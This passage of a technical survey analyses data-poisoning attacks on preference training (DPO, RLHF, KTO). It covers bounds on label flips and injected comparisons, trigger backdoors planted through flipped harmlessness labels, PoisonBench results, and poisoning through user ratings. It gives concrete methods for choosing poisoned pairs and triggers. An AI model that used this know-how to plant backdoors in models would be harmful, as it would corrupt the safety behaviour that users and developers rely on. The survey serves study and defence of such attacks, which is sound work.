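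The linear program of Kusaka and colleagues gives a certificate at least as strong as any of the three limits on gradient movement. Whole flips are a special case of fractional flips, so if the flips in the smallest successful fractional attack total more than $K$, no attack with $K$ whole flips can succeed. The three limits also hold for fractional flips that add up to $K$, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. So whenever one of them rules out an exact attack with $K$ flips, the linear program does too. The same argument applies to an attack with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if we replace the equation in the program with a limit on the residual, which keeps the problem convex.

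Neither paper makes this comparison, but it means that a defender who knows the features can compute a stronger certificate using the method that Kusaka and colleagues designed to reduce the number of labels an attacker must flip. The simpler formulas are still useful because they take less computation and show which properties of the data matter.

Each of these certificates covers only one target. An attacker who wants longer responses would accept any of many policies, so ruling out one leaves the others open. The protected region around a target can also be small. If the gradient at the target stays above $\varepsilon$, the trained parameters are at least $\varepsilon/(N\beta^2+\lambda)$ away, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on the parameters. That distance may be negligible for a large dataset. The reported experiments do not apply the certificates to any attack.

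### Tests on human preference data

Yang and colleagues tested both searches on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a set of comparisons between Reddit comments. A small frozen language model supplied 768 features per response. To compare the searches directly, they took 50 pairs, chose seven labels at random, and set the target gradient to the one that flipping those labels would cancel. This guaranteed that a perfect attack existed.

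Both methods found exactly the seven chosen labels. The lattice method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy method 0.00014 seconds. The policy trained on the poisoned labels was at an $\ell_1$ distance of about 0.224 from the policy trained on honest labels. In related runs on the same dataset, the distance between the attacked policy and the target was about 0.012.

The distance of 0.224 shows that flipping 14% of the labels changed the policy. The distance of 0.012 is weaker evidence that the searches work, because a small distance does not show that a method found the right flips. In the runs with different values of $M$, the distance to the target hardly changed even when the lattice method missed most of the correct labels. Yang and colleagues explain that on such a small training set, different flips can lead to similar policies.

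The tests are also easier than the general problem. With 768 features and only 50 comparisons, the equation $Vz=-g^\dagger$ normally has just one solution, which ordinary least squares would find without any search. The same is true of a larger test with 401 comparisons and ten planted flips, and of the synthetic tests, none of which had more comparisons than features. In the larger test, the greedy method recovered more of the planted labels on the low-coherence subset than on the random one, which supports the theory about coherence. But none of these tests measures whether a method can find the solution with the fewest flips when there are many solutions.

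A later experiment in the paper on robust DPO by Yang and colleagues is closer to that situation. It used 160,000 comparisons from the same dataset and 384 features. The target was the honest policy reflected through the reference policy, so the poisoned model should learn the opposite of what DPO would otherwise have learned. Flipping every label would produce this target exactly, because it changes the sign of every implicit reward gap. The greedy method was allowed to flip 48,000 labels (30%) and reduced the gradient at the target to 9.4% of its original length.

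The choice of labels made a large difference. Over sets of 100 candidate responses, the attacked policy's KL divergence from the honest one was 0.289, compared with 0.155 from flipping the 48,000 labels with the largest individual gradient shifts and 0.041 from flipping 48,000 random labels. The trained parameters ended about 30.7 from the honest ones, compared with 40.3 for the target. The paper does not report how close the trained policy came to the target, and a small gradient does not show that it came close when the loss is nearly flat in some directions.

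With smaller budgets, the attack fell much further short. Yang and colleagues repeated it on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. The table shows the length of the gradient remaining at the target as a share of its length before the attack.

| Labels flipped | Stanford Human Preferences | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 70% | 68% |
| 10% | 49% | 52% | 48% |
| 20% | 24% | 27% | 27% |
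| 30% | 10% | 17% | 15% |

The policies followed the same pattern. Across the three datasets, the KL divergence from the honest policy, computed over the two responses in each held-out pair, rose from 0.010–0.015 with 5% of labels flipped to 0.071–0.120 with 30% flipped.

These figures do not rule out a 5% attack on this target, because the greedy method can miss better solutions and the smaller attacks were only the first flips from a run planned for 30%. They suggest that reversing everything a model learns requires flipping many labels, while the language-model tests by Kusaka and colleagues show that flipping 5% or less can be enough for a narrower aim such as longer responses.

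Yang and colleagues also ran the greedy search on their network with eight hidden units, using a target trained on completely reversed labels. With 30% of labels flipped, the gradient at the target fell to 9.7% of its original length, and the trained policy's KL divergence from the honest one was 0.213. The search also worked on this small nonlinear model, but the guarantee that training ends near the target does not apply to it.

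### Which guarantees need a reward model

Kusaka and colleagues extend their results to DPO using the optimal policy it shares with two-stage RLHF, but this step is unnecessary for log-linear policies. With $w=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$ and $\Phi$ built from the policy's own features, label vectors $q$ with the same $\Phi q$ give the same DPO loss at every parameter value, with or without a penalty. The linear program, the lower and upper bounds on the number of flipped labels, and the result about richer features therefore require linearity but not a reward model.

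The results on trained features require a reward model, or at least a model of the same form, because they assume that a linear output layer scores a trained representation of the whole response. A language model trained by DPO does not compute its implicit reward that way.

The lower bound and certificates of Yang and colleagues follow from the constant gradient shift, so they too need only linearity. Their guarantee that training ends near the target also needs the penalty on the parameters. Neither paper proves how many flips an attacker needs when DPO trains every layer of a language model.

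## Adding invented comparisons to the dataset

Adding comparisons can take more changes than flipping labels because the honest labels stay in place. If annotators have labelled a pair 8 to 2, four flips change the count to 4 to 6. An attacker who only adds labels to that pair needs ten to reach the same proportion, 8 to 12. Adding comparisons between other responses can reduce that number. In a log-linear policy with a single feature and no penalty on the parameters, seven are enough if the invented responses differ twice as much in that feature as the original two.

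Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, ask how many comparisons an attacker must add to impose a target policy, under two-stage RLHF and under DPO. Let $\hat\pi(D)$ be the policy that results from training on the clean data together with a set $D$ of added comparisons. The attacker solves

$$\min_D\;|D|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\big\lVert\hat\pi(D)-\pi^\dagger\big\rVert_1\le\varepsilon.$$

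The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the size of $D$ and reports no experiments.

### The attacker's assumed powers

The attacker knows the clean dataset, the reference policy and the training method, including its penalties. For any vector $z$, the attacker can find two responses whose features differ by exactly $z$. Nika and colleagues explain that for a language model this means starting from one response and finding another at roughly a chosen offset in the embedding space. They give no method for doing this, and it may be difficult because text, unlike a vector, cannot vary continuously.

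The main results are for log-linear policies and linear rewards. Both the DPO loss and the reward-model loss include a quadratic penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the parameters. All feature vectors have length at most 1, so the features of two responses can differ by at most 2. The formulas below are for a single response to a prompt, the only setting the paper covers for DPO. For RLHF, it also covers tasks with a sequence of decisions.

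### Why copies of one comparison are enough

Suppose first that there are no clean data. Training ends at the target parameters $\theta^\dagger$ if the pull of the added comparisons exactly balances the penalty there:

$$\lambda(\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}})=\sum_i\sigma(-s_i)\,o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the implicit reward gap by which the target policy favours the labelled winner of comparison $i$. Taking the inner product of both sides with $\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}$ gives

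$$\lambda\rho^2=\sum_i\frac{s_i}{1+e^{s_i}},\qquad \rho=\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert.$$

The fraction $s/(1+e^s)$ reaches its maximum, $c\approx0.2785$, at a gap of about 1.28. A comparison with a smaller gap does little to separate the target from the reference policy, while one with a larger gap has little weight in the gradient because the target policy already fits its label well. Each comparison therefore contributes at most $c$, so the attacker needs at least $\lambda\rho^2/c$ comparisons.

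That number, rounded up, is also enough. The attacker picks a comparison whose feature difference points from the reference parameters towards the target, scales that difference so that the copies together move the parameters exactly to the target, and adds the required number of copies. With a penalty of $\lambda=1$ and a distance of $\rho=10$, the attacker needs 360 copies, since $100/0.2785\approx359.1$.

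The underlying result comes from *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015), which studies a teacher who knows the learning algorithm and wants the smallest training set that produces a chosen model. For logistic regression with a quadratic penalty, Liu and Zhu prove that $\lceil\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2/c\rceil$ identical examples suffice and that no smaller set does. Ridge regression, which predicts a number, needs only one example, because the teacher can make its label as large as necessary. A preference label records only which response won, so the attacker has to repeat the comparison. Liu and Zhu compare the penalty to a prior belief, which takes more examples to overcome the stronger it is.

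The number of copies does not depend on $\beta$ as long as the attacker can offset a smaller $\beta$ with a larger feature difference, which can be at most 2. The gap at the target can therefore be at most $2\beta\rho$, so reaching 1.28 requires $\beta\rho$ to be at least 0.64. This holds at $\beta=0.1$ and $\rho=10$, where the attacker needs a feature difference of about 1.28. At $\beta=0.01$ with the same $\rho$, the largest possible gap is 0.2, and the attacker needs 1,111 copies instead of 360.

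### Bounds with and without clean data

For two-stage RLHF, let $w^\dagger$ be the reward weights for which the target policy is optimal. For DPO, let $\tau$ be the maximum allowed distance between the trained parameters and the target parameters. Nika and colleagues prove the following bounds on the number of added comparisons.

| Method | No clean data | $N$ clean comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage RLHF | At most $\left\lceil\lambda\lVert w^\dagger\rVert^2/c\right\rceil$ | At most $\left\lceil(\lambda\lVert w^\dagger\rVert^2+2N\lVert w^\dagger\rVert)/c\right\rceil$ |
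| DPO | $2\left\lceil\lambda(\rho-\tau)^2/(2c)\right\rceil$ | At least $2\left\lceil\lambda(\rho-\tau)^2/(2c)\right\rceil-N$ |

Without clean data, the RLHF bound grows with the square of the length of the reward weight vector, and the DPO bound grows with the square of the target's distance from the reference parameters. The DPO formula rounds up to an even number because the construction lists half of the copies in reverse order with the opposite label. Reversing both the pair and its label leaves the comparison unchanged, so rounding to an even number is unnecessary and can overstate the minimum by one. In the worked case, rounding up to a whole number or to an even number gives 360.

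With clean data, the attacker must also outweigh the honest comparisons, which adds the term $2N\lVert w^\dagger\rVert$ for RLHF. For DPO, let $\theta_{\text{clean}}$ be the parameters that the clean data alone would produce. When $\tau$ is negligible, the upper bound is

$$2\left\lceil\frac{(\beta N+\lambda)\,\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{clean}}\rVert\,\big(3\lVert\theta^\dagger\rVert+\lVert\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert\big)}{2c}\right\rceil.$$

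It falls to zero if the clean data already produce the target and otherwise grows with the amount of clean data.

The RLHF formula with clean data fails for targets very close to the reference policy. If the target is the reference policy itself, $w^\dagger$ is zero and the formula gives zero as the number of comparisons to add, even though the clean data would move the policy away from the target. An appendix to the paper requires $\lVert w^\dagger\rVert$ to be at least about 0.64 so that the invented comparisons do not need impossibly large feature differences. This condition also excludes the targets for which the formula fails.

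Another theorem in the paper allows the RLHF policy to differ from the target by up to a given tolerance in KL divergence. The upper bound on the number of added comparisons then has two terms. The first grows with the square of $\beta$ times the target's KL divergence from the reference policy, less the tolerance. The second grows with the amount of clean data, $N$. It is proportional to $N$ in the theorem, but the proof ends with $N^2$.

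If reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, the policy chooses the response with the highest reward, so the attacker needs only the right ranking. For $S$ prompts with $A$ responses each, Nika and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of comparisons needed, proportional to $\lambda SA$ times the square of the margin by which the target must beat its alternatives. Any positive margin is enough, so when there are no clean data the attacker can make it tiny and needs only one comparison, however large $S$ and $A$ are. Liu and Zhu likewise find that one example is enough to teach a logistic regression model without an intercept the boundary between two classes, as long as the size of its weights does not matter.

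### What the lower bound rules out

The lower bound for DPO subtracts $N$, the number of clean comparisons, because in the best case for the attacker these already belong to an ideal attack. The bound therefore gets weaker as the clean dataset grows. In the worked case, 360 clean comparisons make it vacuous, meaning that it rules out no attack. With the same penalty and the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF, it is vacuous unless the target is more than about 212 from the reference parameters. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is vacuous when $N$ is too large, but argue that attackers' targets often differ greatly from the reference policy.

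Yang and colleagues summarize the paper as showing that the number of added comparisons an attacker needs grows linearly with the size of the original dataset. But the linear growth appears only in the upper bounds, which show how many comparisons are enough, not how many are necessary.

The argument that Yang and colleagues use for flips also applies to added comparisons. It shows that an attacker must add at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ comparisons, the same minimum as for flips, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the target. If a dataset grows while its comparisons disagree with the target in the same proportions, $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$ grows roughly linearly with the dataset's size $N$, and so does this minimum.

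The figure of 360 also depends on requiring the exact parameters. For example, if a prompt has two responses with a single feature, equal to 1 for the first and $-1$ for the second, a reference policy with parameter 0 gives them equal probabilities. A parameter of 10 makes the first response practically certain, but a parameter of 3 already gives it a probability of 99.75%. With $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, 43 copies of the comparison between these responses are enough to reach 3. An attacker who cares about behaviour would rarely add the extra copies needed to reach 10.

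The lower bound allows for this through $\tau$, which must be large enough to include every set of parameters whose policy is within the permitted distance of the target. The proof assumes that policies always change at some minimum rate as the parameters change. Log-linear policies don't meet this assumption, because they change less and less as they approach certainty. The assumption holds if the parameters stay within a fixed range, but $\tau$ may then be so large that the lower bound is very weak.

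### Does DPO resist injection better?

To compare the methods, Nika and colleagues divide the lower bound for DPO by the upper bound for RLHF. Let $n_{\text{DPO}}$ and $n_{\text{RLHF}}$ be the smallest numbers of added comparisons that achieve the attacker's goal. Their Theorem 6.1 states that $n_{\text{DPO}}\ge\kappa\,n_{\text{RLHF}}$, where

$$\kappa=\frac{\lambda(\rho-\tau)^2/c-N}{\left\lceil(\lambda\lVert w^\dagger\rVert^2+2N\lVert w^\dagger\rVert)/c\right\rceil}.$$

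They point out that $\kappa$ grows with $\rho$ and conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the reference policy. They interpret this to mean that DPO tends more strongly to stay close to the reference policy under attack.

That conclusion overlooks the fact that a more distant target also needs a larger reward. An appendix to the paper gives the equation that the reward must satisfy. If the reward model and the policy share the same features, its solution is

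$$w^\dagger=\beta(\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}),$$

so $\lVert w^\dagger\rVert=\beta\rho$. The paper does not substitute this into the comparison. With no clean data, negligible tolerance and no rounding, the result is

$$\kappa=\frac{\lambda\rho^2/c}{\lambda\beta^2\rho^2/c}=\frac{1}{\beta^2}.$$

How many more added comparisons DPO needs than RLHF depends on $\beta$, not on how far away the target is. DPO needs about 100 times as many as RLHF at $\beta=0.1$, the same number at $\beta=1$, and a quarter as many at $\beta=2$.

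The factor of 100 comes from using the same penalty for both methods, because that penalty restrains DPO $1/\beta^2$ times as strongly as it restrains the reward model. If the DPO penalty is instead $\beta^2$ times the reward-model penalty, the two losses match and the ratio of the bounds falls to 1, apart from rounding. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses $\beta=0.1$ and no clean data.

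| Distance from reference to target | DPO, penalty 1 | Two-stage RLHF, penalty 1 | DPO, penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 360 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 | 8,978 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 35,912 | 360 | 360 |

When the penalties match, the same four copied comparisons produce the target at distance 10 under either method. Because the losses match, the smallest successful attack is also the same size under both methods when the dataset contains honest comparisons.

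Theorem 6.1 compares a strongly penalized DPO model with a weakly penalized reward model, so it does not show that removing the reward model makes training safer. The strong penalty would hinder learning from honest data just as much, since teaching the policy at distance 10 with honest comparisons would also require 360 of them instead of 4. A developer who tuned each penalty to learn well from honest labels would have little reason to set them equal. The original DPO loss has no penalty on the parameters, so $\lambda=0$ and the lower bound is zero for every target.

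Even with equal penalties, clean data weaken the theorem's result. For $\lambda=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\rho=10$, $\kappa$ is about 90 with no clean data but falls below 1 once there are 44 clean comparisons. The theorem then no longer implies that DPO needs more added comparisons than RLHF. It does not imply the opposite either, because the bounds may be far from the true minimum. For a fixed amount of clean data, $\kappa$ rises with the distance, as Nika and colleagues say, but only towards a limit of $1/\beta^2$.

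If the reward model and the policy use different features, the ratio depends on how large the reward weights must be to express the target. Either method could then need more added comparisons than the other, even if their penalties would match with shared features.

### Injection attacks on neural policies

None of these bounds applies to a neural policy. Nika and colleagues say it is unclear whether their attacks are feasible for general policies and rewards. As with label flips, a zero gradient at the target would not guarantee that training ends there.

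A developer could also weaken the attack by removing exact duplicates, which would reduce 360 copies to one. In the worked case with $\beta=0.1$, a single comparison can move the parameters by at most 0.1 of the required distance of 10. The attacker could instead use different texts with the same feature difference, which would have the same effect on a log-linear policy, but would have to find a suitable pair for each comparison. Liu and Zhu mention that a teacher could require more varied examples, but do not calculate how many. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much injected data the attack would require on a real language model.

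## Experiments with flipped labels and triggers on language models

In some experiments on language models, a few hundred poisoned comparisons were enough to plant a backdoor. The number needed depends on which comparisons the attacker picks, how long training lasts and which trigger marks the poisoned prompts.

All the models trained in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 32 billion parameters. In most cases, training changed only low-rank adapters, small sets of weights added to a frozen network. The figures may not hold for the much larger models of 2026.

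### Choosing which labels to flip

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) poisoned the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a set of 42,537 comparisons in which annotators picked the less harmful of two replies. They then used DPO to train Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on the poisoned data, with $\beta=0.1$ in most runs. To plant a backdoor, they appended a trigger to prompts and flipped the labels, so that the more harmful reply counted as preferred. In a separate attack, they flipped labels without changing the prompts.

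The simplest attacker flips the labels of randomly chosen pairs. A more sophisticated attacker first trains a policy on the clean data and computes, for each pair, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The attacker then flips the pairs with the highest values of this difference, which Pathmanathan and colleagues call the DPO score. They also tried ranking pairs by the projection of each pair's gradient onto the average gradient.

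The models were tested on 200 prompts. GPT-4 rated the responses to triggered prompts from 1, a refusal, to 5, full compliance with a harmful request. The table gives the average ratings for Llama 2.

| Pairs poisoned | Random, 2 passes | By score, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | By score, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
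| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five passes through the data, about 212 pairs picked by score did as much damage as about 1,700 random ones. The paper's claim that 0.5% poison is enough against DPO comes from this result. After two passes, the same 0.5% had almost no effect. The ratings are noisy, since 5% random poison scored lower than 4% after five passes.

A second measure uses a reward model trained on unpoisoned data to score the responses to each prompt with and without the trigger. A larger difference between the scores means a stronger backdoor. On Llama 2 after five passes, the difference was 2.46 with 0.5% of the data poisoned, picked by score, and 3.02 with 4% poisoned, picked at random, so the two results are less closely matched than in GPT-4's ratings.

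On the other two models, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, picked by score, had much less effect than poisoning 4% at random. After five passes, the results were 1.62 against 3.01 on Mistral and 2.49 against 5.25 on Gemma. Raising the share picked by score to 1% gave 4.57 on Mistral and 5.00 on Gemma. Across the three models, choosing pairs by score cut the number needed by a factor of roughly four to eight.

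The more elaborate selection methods did not beat selecting pairs by score. Gradient ranking did better than random selection, but using it to narrow down a larger set of high-scoring pairs usually weakened the attack. On Mistral at 1% poison, for example, it lowered the five-pass result from 4.57 to 2.82. Spreading the chosen pairs over different kinds of harmful request made little difference.

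### Why confidently ranked pairs do the most damage

The DPO gradient weights a falsely labelled pair most heavily when the model confidently prefers the response labelled as rejected. At an implicit reward gap of 5, flipping the label raises the weight from 0.007 to 0.993.

In a poisoned run, all pairs start with a weight of one half. As the model learns from the honest pairs to prefer harmless replies, the weight of the flipped pairs rises. It stays high until the model learns to reverse its ranking when the trigger is present.

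The weight cannot be the whole explanation, however, because in a log-linear policy a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector, $v_i=o_i\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$, whatever the gap. What matters is the direction of that shift. If honest training moved the parameters from $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ to $\theta_{\text{clean}}$, the pair's DPO score is

$$s_i=v_i^{\top}(\theta_{\text{clean}}-\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

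The score therefore measures how strongly flipping a pair's label pushes the model back toward where it was before training on the unflipped labels. If a pair's feature difference is perpendicular to the direction of that training, its score is zero, and flipping it reverses none of the training, however far it shifts the model. In harmlessness data, the high-scoring pairs are probably those in which one reply is clearly harmful and the other clearly is not.

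Pathmanathan and colleagues also call the sigmoid weight in the gradient formula the "DPO score", although they rank pairs by the gap. Among honest labels, the pairs with the widest gaps have the smallest weights. An attacker who picked the largest weights would therefore flip labels that the clean model already disagreed with, which would mostly reinforce what the model had learned.

The same fact may explain why gradient ranking did worse. When the clean policy ranks a pair confidently, that pair's gradient is tiny, and so is its projection onto the average gradient. Ranking by projection would therefore put many of the most damaging pairs near the bottom.

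Filters that discard the examples with the highest loss rely on a trained model fitting honest data better than false data. On Mistral, with 5% of the preference pairs poisoned, discarding the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned ones, however the attacker had selected them. Discarding the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs selected by score, which suggests that the model had fitted them unusually well. This did not work against random or gradient-based selection.

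### Attacks without a trigger

Poisoning took far more data without a trigger. On Mistral, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the labels, picked by score, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random, and they consider 25% impractical for a real attacker. Even randomly chosen pairs with a trigger were more effective than score-chosen pairs without one.

A trigger helps the attacker because no comparisons in the honest data contain it, so the model can fit both the honest and the false labels by behaving differently when the trigger appears. Without a trigger, the false labels have to outweigh honest labels on similar prompts.

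For a log-linear policy, the start of training gives a rough estimate of the effect of flipped labels, because all pairs then have the same weight. Flipping a random fraction $f$ of the labels multiplies the average gradient by $1-2f$, so flipping 25% halves it and flipping 50% cancels it. If the attacker picks pairs by score instead, the gradient along the direction set by the clean labels disappears once the flipped pairs account for half the total score. A quarter of the pairs can be enough to reach that half, which would explain why flipping 25% by score matches flipping 50% at random.

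By this calculation, a model learns nothing in either direction when half its labels are flipped at random. Any harm measured then would come mostly from missing safety training, since the labels would not favour harmful replies. Attacks with narrower aims, such as making responses longer in the tests by Kusaka and colleagues, can require much less poisoned data.

### Picking pairs for a model the attacker cannot see

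To compute DPO scores, the attacker needs the whole dataset and a copy of the victim's model to train. An attacker without that access could compute them on another model and hope that the same pairs score highest on the victim's. Pathmanathan and colleagues checked how much the top-scoring pairs overlapped across the three models. Among the top 0.5% of pairs, Mistral and Gemma shared 22%, far more than the 0.5% expected by chance. Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

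This is weak evidence for transfer because it comes from comparing lists of pairs, with no reported test of training one model on pairs picked using another. Different pairs might also do similar damage, in which case a small overlap would understate how well an attack transfers.

### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

The same paper states in its abstract that an attacker can poison DPO with 0.5% of the data, while poisoning PPO-based methods takes at least 4%. The PPO figure comes from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), which used the same harmlessness data with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. In that paper, too, the attacker adds a trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful reply as preferred.

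With random pairs and one pass of PPO, their threshold was 5%. At 4%, models of both sizes still behaved safely when the trigger was present. With two passes, 3% was enough, although the backdoor was weaker than the one 5% produced in a single pass. An attack limited to prompts about murder also worked at 3%, but it generalized poorly to other harmful topics.

The 0.5% figure therefore comes from score-chosen pairs and five passes, while the 4% figure comes from random pairs and one pass. With random pairs and two passes, DPO on Llama 2 behaved much like PPO. The trigger caused a reward difference of 0.41 at 4% poison and 2.12 at 5%. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that DPO showed no extra vulnerability to random poisoning. They also found similar results for both methods at 10% random poison, but that share is above both thresholds, so the test cannot show which method can be compromised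 with less poison.

Careful selection of pairs may help an attacker more against DPO than against PPO. Rando and Tramèr tested a close counterpart of the DPO score by poisoning the pairs that a clean reward model scored as differing most in harmfulness. The resulting reward models did about as badly as those trained with randomly chosen poisoned pairs, although selection made the attack weaker at 0.5% poison and stronger at 3%. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two training stages protect it against selected pairs. This is untested, because neither paper trained both methods on the same selected pairs for the same number of passes.

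### Which stage gave the protection

Rando and Tramèr also tested the reward model separately and found it much easier to corrupt than the policy. They measured its accuracy as how often it scored the harmless reply above the harmful one. For the 7B model, poisoning a random 0.5% of the data lowered accuracy on triggered prompts from 73.3% to 42.5%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so the problem would not have shown up in a normal test.

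At 4% poison, the reward model's accuracy with the trigger was 30.4%. A model that is right 74% of the time would score 26% if the trigger reversed every ranking, so the corruption was nearly complete. Yet a policy trained against this reward model still refused harmful requests. Changing the policy took 5% poison, while 0.5% was enough to push the reward model below chance. The resistance must have come from the reinforcement-learning stage, since the reward model had almost none.

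PPO learns only from replies the policy generates, and a policy that starts out refusing harmful requests seldom generates one that the corrupted reward model would score highly. Triggered prompts are also rare. The developer in this experiment reuses the reward model's prompts for reinforcement learning, so with 0.5% poison only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger. More poison makes triggered prompts more common and the reward model more confident. Two passes at 3% included more triggered prompts than one pass at 5% but produced a weaker backdoor, so the state of the reward model mattered too.

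The attack Rando and Tramèr describe requires the developer to reuse the preference data's prompts for reinforcement learning. If the developer drew fresh prompts instead, the trigger would probably never appear during that stage. DPO does not allow this substitution, because it trains directly on the attacker's prompts and labels.

These results change how DPO's lack of a reward model should be interpreted. The reward model was the vulnerable part of this pipeline, so dropping only reinforcement learning would not have removed the vulnerability. Inspecting the reward model could still have helped, but only if the tester happened to include the trigger.

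### Why a lower β makes poisoning easier

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that backdoors in Llama 2 became stronger as $\beta$ fell, with 4% and 5% of the data poisoned. They explain that a lower $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference policy. Yang and colleagues remark that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip. The two claims are compatible because a smaller $\beta$ weakens honest labels equally, and a smaller reward gap is then enough to change the policy.

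Suppose annotators label a pair 100 times and prefer A to B in 80 cases, the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, and an attacker wants the trained policy to favour B by at least 99 to 1. The required gap in implicit reward is $\beta\log 99$, which is 4.6 at $\beta=1$ and 0.46 at $\beta=0.1$. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the attacker must flip 79 labels when $\beta=1$ but only 42 when $\beta=0.1$, although each flip shifts the gradient by a tenth as much at the lower value.

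This calculation assumes that training reaches the minimum, which real runs seldom do. With plain gradient descent, the first steps are proportional to $\beta$, so a lower $\beta$ could leave the model *less* poisoned if training stops early. Pathmanathan and colleagues used RMSprop, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. This cancels most of the factor $\beta$, so the first steps are about the same size whatever the value of $\beta$.

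Later steps differ because the weights fall at different speeds. Once the log-ratios of two responses differ by 20 in the direction of the label, the pair's weight is about two billionths at $\beta=1$ and 0.12 at $\beta=0.1$. With the lower value, the pair keeps changing the model long after its effect would have become negligible at $\beta=1$. This happens with both correct and false labels, so a low $\beta$ strengthens whatever the model learns from the data, including the backdoor.

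### Twenty-two models and the effect of scale

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with one pass through the data. The benchmark has two attacks, both of which use a trigger in the prompt. In content injection, the attacker uses GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the preferred responses in 3% of HH-RLHF so that they mention a brand or a political term, and leaves the labels unchanged. In alignment deterioration, the attacker flips labels on 5% of UltraFeedback to damage one quality, such as helpfulness. The attacker picks pairs whose responses are about equally good overall but differ in that quality, which makes the flips hard to notice.

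Content injection is scored by how much more often the model mentions the target when given the trigger than a clean model does. Alignment deterioration is scored by the drop in a reward model's rating for the damaged quality. The table averages each attack's scores over its four targets.

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Extra mentions (percentage points) | Drop in quality (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
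| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 3, 14, 32 | 8, 16, 78, 54 | 16, 27, 31, 33 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4, 14 | 37, 82 | 24, 29 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 | 13, 17 |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 | 20, 24 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 | 20, 25 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6, 9 | 2, 1 | 24, 27 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that scale has a mixed effect, which is true for content injection. With label flips, however, the larger model's score fell more in every family, partly because it started higher. A clean Qwen 2.5 model scored 46 for helpfulness at 0.5 billion parameters and 65 at 14 billion. With the trigger, the poisoned versions scored about 10 and 12. Since both ended at nearly the same score, the larger model was neither easier to corrupt nor better protected on this measure.

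Without the trigger, most poisoned models stayed within 2 points of their clean counterparts under both attacks. Helpfulness and instruction-following declined most, and honesty hardly changed in many models.

The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. With Llama 3 8B and one target brand, a trigger that reads like a natural question raised mentions of the brand by 6 percentage points, while an out-of-place word raised them by 97. The main comparison used the natural question, so a low score there does not show that a model is safe. The question's wording also mattered, since the original lowered Llama 3 8B's helpfulness by 48 points, while paraphrases lowered it by 2 to 19.

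Some triggers generalized in a more orderly way. In another test, every prompt included a line giving the year, and the poisoned prompts named one of two consecutive years. The poisoned behaviour also appeared for later years that were not in the data, but not for earlier years. Llama 3 8B scored about 63 for helpfulness with the earlier years and between 27 and 32 with the poisoned and later years.

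To study the share of poison, Fu and colleagues varied it from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a line to the logarithm of how often the target appeared. For Llama 3 8B and the same brand, the fit was

$$\log f = 143.37\,r-7.41,$$

where $f$ is the frequency of mentions and $r$ the poisoned share of the data. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies mentions by about 4.2. They infer that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but the formula points the other way. At 0.1% poison, mentions rise by only about 15% from a starting frequency of 0.06%. The line also cannot hold for all shares. For one political target, the fit for the same model passes 100% before the share reaches 3%.

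In a comparison of training methods on Llama 2 7B, the average drop in quality was 30 points with DPO and 23 with IPO, which has a finite target for each pair. This fits Azar and colleagues' argument that DPO overfits unanimous labels. The IPO backdoor was weaker but also less contained, because the IPO model changed more than the DPO model on prompts without the trigger. PoisonBench includes no PPO model, so it doesn't show how these methods compare with reinforcement learning.

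### Poisoning through user feedback

An ordinary user can rate a model's answers but cannot edit the training file or write the responses in it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what such a user could do if the developer trains on ratings. The user asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a positive rating whenever it produces the false one. Because the user chooses the prompts, they have more freedom than an annotator who only sets labels, but less than one who can invent whole comparisons.

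Most of the experiments used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single ratings rather than pairs. Hillel and colleagues simulated the feedback and trained Zephyr 7B on 200 poisoned examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. The false statement described a nonexistent animal. In multiple-choice questions, the share of answers that accepted the animal as real rose from 5% to 51%. It reached 65% when the attacker's prompts also contained the question that others would later ask.

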